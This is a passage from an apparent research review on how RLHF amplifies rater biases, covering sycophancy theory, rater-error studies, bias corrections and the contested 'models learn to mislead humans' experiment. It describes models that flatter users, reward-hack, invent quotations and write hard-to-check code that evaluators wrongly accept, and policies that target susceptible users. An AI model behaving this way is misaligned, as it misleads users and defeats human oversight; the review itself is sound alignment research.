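The formula uses each response's rank but not its score, so the size of the reward gap can be irrelevant. In the muscle example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so the developer gets a correction only if all *N* responses are corrections. The chance of agreement is therefore 1 − 0.8<sup>*N*</sup>, which is 59% for *N* = 4 and 97% for *N* = 16. It would be the same if raters favoured agreement only 51% of the time and the reward model had learned this perfectly. If the starting policy agrees 1% of the time, best-of-16 raises this to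 15% and best-of-400 to 98%.

Real responses also differ in clarity, length and other qualities, so some corrections will outscore some agreeing answers. This weakens the amplification, and the size of the bias matters again because it affects how much the scores of corrections and agreeing answers overlap.

### When the average points the wrong way

Strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring responses, which may not resemble the average response. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can reverse the direction of the effect as optimisation pressure increases.

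Suppose that one correction in twenty is so tactful and well explained that raters prefer it to agreement 73% of the time, while the other corrections lose to agreement 73% of the time. Agreeing answers then score 1, the excellent corrections score 2 and the rest score 0. The mean reward for corrections is only 0.1, far below the reward for agreement. Starting from 20%, agreement rises to 34% at a pressure of 1, but falls to 8% at a pressure of 4, because most of the policy's answers are now excellent corrections.

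Shapira and colleagues prove that raters can prefer agreement most of the time even though corrections earn a higher average reward. Suppose a fifth of agreeing answers are so fawning that they beat a correction only 1% of the time, while the other agreeing answers win 70% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 56% of comparisons, but the fawning answers have such low rewards that the average reward for agreement is 0.24 below that for corrections.

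Under the weak-pressure rule, agreement should fall, and it does at pressures below about 0.12. But at pressures of 1, 2 and 4, it rises from 20% to 32%, 52% and 86% respectively. Training removes the fawning but not the agreement. A developer who looked only at average rewards would have expected the model to become less sycophantic.

These examples assume that the highest scores reflect what raters prefer. If those scores come from errors in the reward model, strong optimisation selects for the errors instead, as experiments on overoptimisation show.

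### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often public reward models favour agreement. In each prompt, the user either added a tentative answer to a factual question or replied to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They generated 64 responses per prompt with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the responses.

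Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and this share was about the same for the larger reward models as for the smallest. On the remaining prompts, responses that corrected the user scored higher, so optimisation should have made the model less sycophantic there.

They tested that prediction by applying best-of-N sampling to a different model's ordinary responses. As *N* increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell where it had favoured correction. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than its starting policy.

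The test was not very demanding, because the same reward model measured the tilt and then selected the responses. It does provide evidence that a tilt measured on responses written to instruction also appears in ordinary ones. Shapira and colleagues also acknowledge that the two instructions may have produced different styles, and that the reward models may have rewarded an encouraging tone rather than agreement itself. Some of the prompts fit the definition of sycophancy poorly. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no error to correct.

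A larger gap is that the experiment starts with trained reward models and does not measure the raters behind them. The tilt might come from the raters, as the theory proposes, or from errors in learning their preferences. Other studies examine whether raters favour agreement, and Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update is consistent with the theory.

Sycophancy can also increase without any visible preference for agreement in the data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. After DPO, the model abandoned correct answers 32% of the time when the user pressured it, up from 12%.

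Blank and colleagues had another AI model score every response in the training data with the agreement measure from Shapira and colleagues. Preferred responses were less agreeable than rejected ones by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time.

The likely source was the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the data, a large, fairly sycophantic model wrote every preferred response, and a small model that rarely gave in wrote every rejected one. When Blank and colleagues trained on that half with the labels swapped, the rate fell to 0.6%.

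This is consistent with the theorems, which assume that the reward model has learned raters' preferences on every prompt. Only 4% of the OLMo 3 data was multi-turn conversations, so the policy had to generalise from other prompts when a user objected. But the result does mean that a model's sycophancy is not enough to show that its raters were biased. It also complicates a suggestion by Shapira and colleagues that feedback from AI models or explicit rules could avoid human bias, since the OLMo 3 preferences came from AI models.

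### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that keeps as much of RLHF's effect as possible. They look for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result, measured by KL divergence, that agrees with false claims no more often than the starting policy did. They prove that there is only one, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false claim, where

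$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the muscle example, λ is 1 at every pressure, which exactly cancels the raters' bias and returns agreement to 20%. The penalty is minimal because it doesn't change the relative probabilities RLHF gave to the different corrections, or to the different agreeing answers. It also doesn't remove the sycophancy the model had before RLHF, so the model still misinforms one user in five.

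Calculating λ separately for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single value that prevents an increase on average. Either version needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, which is difficult because people often imply their views and a response can endorse a view by omitting something. Any practical detector will make mistakes, and the policy will learn to exploit those mistakes once the detector is part of the reward.

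The penalty also applies only when the user's claim is false, so a developer has to know which claims are false, and ratings alone cannot provide that information. Applying the penalty to every claim would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

Nobody has tested the minimal penalty end to end, and Shapira and colleagues describe this part of their work as theoretical. They cite as support *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, in which Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity and subtracted its score from the reward. They asked a language model for feedback on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Best-of-N sampling of up to 32 responses made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the original reward, and less with the penalty. But they did not use the minimal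 λ or train a policy on the penalised reward. Training would have given the policy more opportunity to exploit the classifier.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used reinforcement learning with a penalty for agreement as one of five parts of the reward. This reduced sycophancy in five models, including by up to 17 percentage points on a test with a form of pressure absent from training. They didn't need to know which claims were false, because they compared each response with the model's own answer to the same question without the user's opinion. This can stop a user from talking the model out of a correct answer, but it can't fix an answer that was wrong to begin with. Because the reward had four other parts, the experiment doesn't show what the smallest possible correction would achieve, or how much of RLHF's benefit it would preserve.

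### Raters who wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters would prefer agreement to accuracy. Raters may like responses that seem supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief and therefore think the agreeing response is correct.

If shared beliefs are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when people rate responses to their own prompts, because the rater and the prompt writer then have the same misconceptions. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that RLHF produces more sycophantic models in this case than when independent raters judge the responses. This matters for chatbots that learn from their users' ratings, since those users nearly always wrote the prompts themselves.

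*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from three sets of human comparisons. For false claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena users, who vote on answers to their own questions, preferred the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, annotators preferred the more agreeable response 2.3 points less often.

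That fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. Across all claims, the largest difference was in a third dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers would need authors and independent raters to judge the same pairs of responses.

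## Studies of raters and attempts to correct their ratings

The amplification theorems assume that ratings are biased, so their practical importance depends on how biased real raters are. To measure this bias, researchers need a standard of quality independent of the ratings. Without one, they cannot distinguish raters' mistakes from their preferences. Factual accuracy is the clearest such standard because researchers can look up the facts.

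### Confident wording hides factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether the tone of a response affects how many errors raters notice. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers then marked each response for errors, under instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues also checked a subset of 300 responses themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of responses marked as containing a factual error:

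| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found errors about three times as often in cautious responses as in authoritative ones, while the closer check found them half as often. The percentages in the last column correspond to about six errors in 48 cautious responses and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, so the difference in true error rates could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the difference in how many errors crowdworkers missed, which was 5 percentage points for cautious responses and 22 for authoritative ones.

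Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased, and independent fact-checkers would have provided a better standard. But whether a product description contains a false statement is a question of fact, so the missed errors are real.

Raters also shared these mistakes. The crowd figures use the most common answer from several raters, so they omit an error only when most raters miss it. In a companion experiment, raters' agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which Hosking and colleagues considered good. Raters passed more than 97% of the attention checks, so a developer relying on agreement and attention checks would have found nothing wrong.

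When raters were asked about specific errors, their general impression of a response still influenced their answers. They marked down responses that answered the wrong question for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although their instructions were to judge factual accuracy separately. A different group scored overall quality, and factual errors lowered those scores much less than refusals did.

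### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied what predicts people's choices in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

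where φ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if response A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weights α<sub>i</sub> show how much each feature matters when the others are held fixed. This simple model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of whether a response would win. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but at an optimisation pressure of 10, an effect of that size could raise a behaviour from 20% of responses to about 74%.

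Users are often right, and a good response should then agree with them, so the regression doesn't show that raters were mistaken. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had an AI grader judge the users' claims as well as the responses. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the user made a false claim about a moral or personal matter. Much of the preference for agreement in this dataset is therefore a preference for agreeing with users who are right.

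Chatbot Arena showed a different pattern, with a gap of 14.2 points for valid factual claims and the 23.4 points already mentioned for false moral or personal ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model trained on many examples of agreement with valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

In a further test with a clearer standard, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. For each, they generated 4,096 responses that agreed with it and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers compared this response with one that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers had no internet access and were not the users who had stated the misconception.

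The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that an AI model also rated as plausible. A majority vote would therefore remove many of the mistakes, but it would fail when most raters believe the misconception.

### Length and formatting

Raters like long, well-formatted answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined about 50,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users. Preferred responses were longer on average than rejected ones (192 words versus 160) and more often contained a list (39% versus 32%). *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used list-style formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time.

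These figures do not show that raters are making errors, because a longer answer may contain more useful information and a list may be easier to read. A preference for length or lists is an error when it leads a rater to choose worse content, and counts of preferred responses cannot show whether that happened.

Zhang and colleagues tested how easily a reward model learns to favour lists and bold text. They removed every comparison containing either from a training set of 71,600. They then added a few comparisons between responses that differed only in formatting, always labelling the formatted one as better, and tested the reward model on 200 new pairs of the same kind.

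| Biased comparisons added | Prefers list | Prefers bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

An addition of 0.7% is at most about 500 comparisons. So few were enough because only the formatting could explain their labels, and nothing left in the training set contradicted them. Ordinary ratings mix biases with differences in content, which should make the biases harder to learn. The test is also very sensitive, because when two responses have the same content, even a tiny reward for lists decides the result. The 77.5% figure therefore measures how often the reward model favours lists, but not how strongly.

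GPT-4, rather than human raters, labelled the original data in this experiment. Still, the results suggest that developers should not ignore a bias just because it affects a small share of comparisons. Deleting those comparisons may not fully remove the bias. After Zhang and colleagues removed all bold text from the training data, the reward model still slightly favoured it, preferring it in 57.5% of 200 pairs, although that is only just outside the range expected by chance.

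### Raters who contradict themselves

People also give ratings when they have no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for raters who scored the same or similar material differently. One rater scored an identical exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another, rating how harmful prompts were, gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems but 0 to a reworded version.

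If contradictions like these were random, averaging would remove them. Ghafouri and colleagues found that they had a direction. They used a dataset described in *PluriHarms* (2026), in which US raters scored the harmfulness of prompts rather than of model responses. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy, they calculated

$$\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected if the prompts were drawn at random}}$$

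and treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average, on a scale of 100.

To test whether filtering out inconsistent raters would change the training labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether most of them scored a prompt above 50. They report that filtering flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 labels changed when they drew only from the consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The dataset has 150 prompts, according to *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026). If the simulation used all of them, 18.6% matches the two counts added together, and filtering out inconsistent raters may have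 flipped only 17 labels, or 11.3%.

Ghafouri and colleagues judge raters by their consistency and do not establish how harmful the prompts really were, so the consistent raters, who were stricter, were not necessarily right. Prompts within a theme also differ in seriousness, so a rater who separates mild requests from dangerous ones gets a higher ratio than one who marks the whole theme as dangerous. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues also do not establish whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

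Repeat tests are good at identifying raters who have no opinion, but they can't identify raters who are consistently wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and would pass every repeat test. A rater with a firm misconception about medicine would also pass.

### Why agreement checks miss shared errors

*JABER* (2026) is a method for checking labels from people and AI models. When their judgements agree, it considers two explanations, that the label is correct or that the raters share a bias, and updates the probability of each as new judgements arrive. More judgements from people with the same bias would not help distinguish between the two.

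Shared errors also make a large pool of raters less informative than it looks. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, then *n* raters are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred raters are worth about nine, and no number of raters is worth more than ten. Correlation by itself makes the average less precise but does not bias it.

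*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that working conditions can cause both correlated and systematic errors. Raters who spend weeks under strain, for example from reading disturbing material, might start to prefer more soothing answers. Suppose rested raters choose the soothing answer 45% of the time and strained raters choose it 65% of the time. If half of the ratings come from strained raters, the soothing answer wins 55% of comparisons, which reverses the rested raters' preference. This would happen even if the raters' errors were independent.

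The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data on raters. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators and people who label unsafe material, and it may not apply to people who compare chatbot answers. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would need records of what each rater had seen and how long they had worked, which developers rarely release.

Individual ratings are hard to obtain. *Whose Gold?* (2026) explains that in PRISM, a widely used preference dataset, each conversation has only one rater, while HelpSteer2 gives only combined scores. MultiPref is an exception, with four ratings for each of 10,461 comparisons, two from crowdworkers and two from experts. Researchers can use such data to see where groups of raters disagree, but not which errors they all share.

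### Counterfactual training pairs

Instead of changing the raters, developers can change the data that the reward model learns from. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five features: length, list-style structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they:

1. found comparisons in which neither response had the feature;
2. had GPT-4o rewrite the losing response to add it;
3. added a new comparison in which the original winner beat the rewritten loser;
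4. mixed in ordinary Chatbot Arena comparisons, so that the data stayed realistic, and retrained the reward model.

In the new comparisons the feature appears only in losing responses, so the reward model learns to score it lower.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured success by how often the reward model disagreed with the majority of three human raters, which they call miscalibration. They used 100 test pairs per feature, in which the two responses differed mainly in that feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the results varied a lot:

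| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The result for sycophancy shows a problem with using raters as the standard. Before the correction, the reward models chose sycophantic responses less often than the raters did. The new training pairs widened this gap, which counted as a larger error. If the raters were wrong to prefer those responses, the reward models may have improved.

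Counterfactual pairs are therefore best suited to biases that a reward model has exaggerated or invented. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that such biases are common. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was slightly negative for people (−0.12) and positive for the reward models (+0.36).

The method assumes that the original winner really was better and that the feature is always unwelcome, although a specialist may need jargon, for example. The method also requires someone to identify the bias and write instructions for adding it, much as the agreement penalty requires a detector for agreement.

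Biases that nobody has identified can persist after such a correction or get worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, but not formatting biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, which is still strong, and its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) keep all the comparisons but reduce the influence of those that look biased. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be both a bank teller and a feminist. Most choose the second, although it cannot be more likely than the first.

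An AI judge reads each comparison and estimates the probability *D* that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then receives a weight

$$w = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

where θ sets how much suspicion it takes to reduce the weight, and *k* sets how sharply the weight falls. (Horter and colleagues call the weight β, but it is not the β of the KL penalty.) With θ = 0.5 and *k* = 10, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a weight of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05. The reward model then learns from

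$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(w\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

so a comparison with a low weight has little effect on the rewards.

Suppose three raters fall for the Linda problem and one doesn't. Let *g* be the lead that the reward model gives the correct answer. The fit maximises

$$\ln\sigma(w_c\,g) + 3\ln\sigma(-w_b\,g)$$

where *w<sub>c</sub>* is the weight on the correct choice and *w<sub>b</sub>* the weight on each biased one. At *g* = 0 the slope is (*w<sub>c</sub>* − 3*w<sub>b</sub>*)/2. The correct answer therefore comes out ahead only if its weight is more than three times the weight of a biased choice. Giving every comparison the same low weight would not help, because the biased answer would still win.

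In experiments by Horter and colleagues, simulated raters chose the biased answer three times out of four on a dataset of questions about 29 cognitive biases. Models trained with equal weights answered correctly about 1.7% of the time. Those trained with the judge's weights answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same model before this training. The advantage remained when the simulated raters were wrong five times out of six, although accuracy fell to 53.5%.

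The questions had known answers, so accuracy could be checked reliably, but the ratings were simulated. The simulated raters were wrong so often that the improvement had to come from the judge. This makes the experiment closer to training on AI feedback than to recovering raters' actual views. Ratings from real people are right more often and might need less correction.

Results depended heavily on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over equal weighting. For the four where it did little better than chance, accuracy rose by 1 point at most. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge's scores were consistently backwards, and reversed them. This safeguard requires a list of biases and some trusted answers, whereas a developer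 could ask a judge about bias in general without listing every kind.

### Modelling what raters know

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater is likely to judge each comparison. According to Horter and colleagues, this adjustment uses either a model's prediction of how difficult the comparison is or the rater's behaviour, such as clicks and time spent. For example, a choice between two explanations of a rare disease would count for less than a choice between two apologies. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those produced by existing methods.

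Horter and colleagues object that this reduces the weight of everyone who answers a hard question, including the people who get it right. In the Linda example, *w<sub>c</sub>* and *w<sub>b</sub>* would be equal, so the biased answer would still win no matter how low their weight was.

The adjustment can still help by changing what the reward model learns across questions. If raters can recognise false statements on easy topics, giving those topics more weight trains the reward model to score accurate answers higher. It may then do the same on hard topics, provided it can distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones there. This requires an estimate of which questions are too hard for raters to judge, but not a list of their biases. The adjustment doesn't correct mistakes that raters make confidently on questions that look easy, and it could increase the effect of those mistakes by giving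 those questions more weight.

### Biases of AI judges

Several of these corrections use an AI model to find or rewrite biased responses, but AI models are biased too. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of responses that were identical except for one kind of formatting. It chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75%. In larger preference datasets, GPT-4 generally favoured lists and bold text more strongly than people did, and it favoured emojis and links, which people did not. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models chose the more sycophantic response about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for human raters.

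A judge's instructions can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model on the criteria for 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to cause problems. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. Another 20 values, picked at random, had effects in both directions.

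A second AI model's opinion may not be independent of the first's. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a reward model that, even after training on HH-RLHF, preferred the response people had rejected in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after this training, but on only 34% of the pairs where it had disagreed with them both times. The human labels may have been wrong in those cases, or the two AI models may have shared a bias. *SEAL* treats the human labels as the truth and attributes part of the disagreement to ambiguous entries, so its data cannot settle which explanation is right.

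Developers can also combine many AI judges and learn how much to trust each one. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) tested this with simulated human ratings, replacing some of the raters with biased ones. The combined system coped with some noise but struggled when the ratings shifted systematically. It learned which judges to trust by predicting those same ratings, so judges that shared the raters' bias would have looked more reliable.

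## Experiments that train models on flawed ratings

Raters overlook errors in some kinds of answer. To test whether training makes such answers more common or more convincing, researchers need a task on which they can measure true quality, human approval and learned reward separately, before and after training.

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether ordinary RLHF can make a model better at convincing people without making it better at the task. Critics later found serious faults in the question-answering part of the experiment.

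### Training for answers that look right

In the question-answering task, the model read a passage and a question about it, then chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and three to five people working without a time limit had established each correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote Python solutions to coding problems. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

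Wen and colleagues trained with three different rewards:

- **Task-specific reward for questions:** a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers and the arguments for them.
- **General reward for questions:** a reward model trained on about 39,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users.
- **Programming reward:** 1 for any program that passed the two easiest tests, and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward stood in for human ratings, which were too few to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program. The two-test reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as strongly as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

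The policies had about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to the questions, and 10 computer science and engineering students to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, or ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the starting policy or the trained one.

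| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. Each figure is based on about 100 items that both the starting policy and the trained policy got wrong.

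The evaluators' false positive rate on the questions rose from below one half before training to well above one half afterwards. If every wrong answer had the average rate, a majority of a large panel of independent evaluators would have rejected the wrong answers before training and accepted them afterwards.

Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones (71% and 76% in the two question-answering cases and 90% in programming). With only ten programmers, the increase in programming errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Evaluators put no less effort into judging the trained policy's outputs than the starting policy's. They used the full three minutes on questions from both policies and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds versus 540).

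### How wrong answers became more convincing

One question asked what could happen if funders redirected money to open-access journals. Both policies chose the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more money. The starting policy offered a vague argument, while the trained policy invented quotations full of economic statistics. The evaluator agreed with the trained policy and cited the statistics as the reason.

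Wen and colleagues found that the starting policy also made up evidence, but that this evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical. It sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. The trained policy's arguments were more consistent, and their fallacies were harder to see.

The trained policy's wrong programs often passed every test that the evaluator wrote. In one example, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The starting policy's program failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained policy also wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made it harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. It made fewer obvious errors, such as reading past the end of a list.

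Some of these changes, such as consistent arguments and programs without careless slips, would improve a correct answer. Invented evidence and unreadable code are harder to defend. Evaluators use inconsistencies and careless slips to spot mistakes, so removing them can raise the false positive rate even when none of the changes is deceptive.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on true correctness and had evaluators judge 160 of the original 250 items. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had under the flawed rewards. On the question-answering task, this may be partly because the reward ignored the argument, so the policy had no incentive to argue well, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

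### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to extend this work. When they reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward, the learned reward again rose but accuracy did not. However, each trained policy gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting policy released with the code already answered B 88.5% of the time.

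Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to determine the answer, and it classified roughly 86 to 88% of them as insufficient. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story.

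The policy had no way to know the answer, so it could do little better than guess, and its accuracy stayed near 50%. The experiment still gave it a strong incentive to sound convincing, because better arguments could raise its reward and the reward model could not check whether a quotation was real.

As a control, Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, and they took the resulting rise in correctness as a sign that their training code worked. This control could not have revealed that the reward models lacked the story, because its reward came from the answer key instead of those models.

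To fix the experiment, Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, that could read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Learned reward and accuracy now rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%.

In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the cut stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell while reward rose, the pattern they define as reward hacking in this comparison. This conflicts with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, since the text was still missing in this run. The new model or the new prompts must have contributed. The run also doesn't contradict the original finding that approval rose while accuracy stayed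 about the same.

Their repair is narrow in scope, and they acknowledge most of its limits. They reran one of the three cases and used no human evaluators, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. So they showed that accuracy can rise with reward, but not whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Both could happen at once. If accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the false positive rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, the share of all answers that were wrong and accepted would fall from about 24% to 20%. Users would be better off overall, but a person checking a wrong answer would be more likely to miss the error.

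Chandna and colleagues barely examined the programming task. They found that the experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

### Whether the missing information was a fair test

When Chandna and colleagues raised these problems, Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. The reward model without the story was meant to represent raters who have too little time to check a long text. They also pointed out that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They said they had not prompted the model to deceive, shown it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving.

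The last point has some merit. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so a rater with three minutes cannot read it all. But the rater can still search the passage for a quotation and discover that it is not there. A reward model that is not given the passage cannot make this check, which is a much more severe limitation, and the 2024 paper didn't mention it.

The reply is weaker on hiding the story from the policy. This removes the honest way to earn reward and does not simulate any weakness in raters, and a developer who noticed it would treat it as a bug. The paper had presented its training as standard practice, in contrast to experiments that induce misbehaviour on purpose, but that contrast no longer holds for the question-answering task.

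The human measurements are still valid. Evaluators had the full passages, and they accepted more wrong answers after training. The question-answering results are therefore good evidence that a policy becomes more persuasive when it cannot find the correct answer and its reward cannot verify it, but weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where the policy usually has the information it needs.

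The programming result is now the stronger of the two because most problem descriptions were complete, and Wen and colleagues described the flawed reward openly and based it on how raters behave. However, the experiment used ten evaluators, one 7-billion-parameter model and a formula instead of real ratings. Repeating it with complete problem descriptions, a reward model trained on human verdicts and more programmers would resolve much of the uncertainty.

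### Why user feedback creates a different incentive

The raters in that experiment were *annotators*, people paid to judge outputs under instructions. Developers can also train on feedback from *users*, such as a thumbs up during an ordinary conversation. User feedback costs the developer nothing and reflects what customers like, but it changes the rewards a policy can get for misleading people.

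A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only benefit from weaknesses that are common among annotators. But it may have a lot of information about a user, from the conversation or stored memories, so it can adapt to that person's weaknesses even if hardly anyone else shares them.

Suppose a share *g* of raters reward a harmful reply with *a* extra points, while the rest mark it down by *b*. A policy that cannot tell them apart gains from the harmful reply only if

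$$g\,a > (1-g)\,b$$

If *g* is 2%, *a* must be more than 49 times as large as *b*. But a policy that can recognise the susceptible 2% can give the harmful reply only to them. It then gains whenever *a* is above zero, and the majority's honest ratings do not protect the minority.

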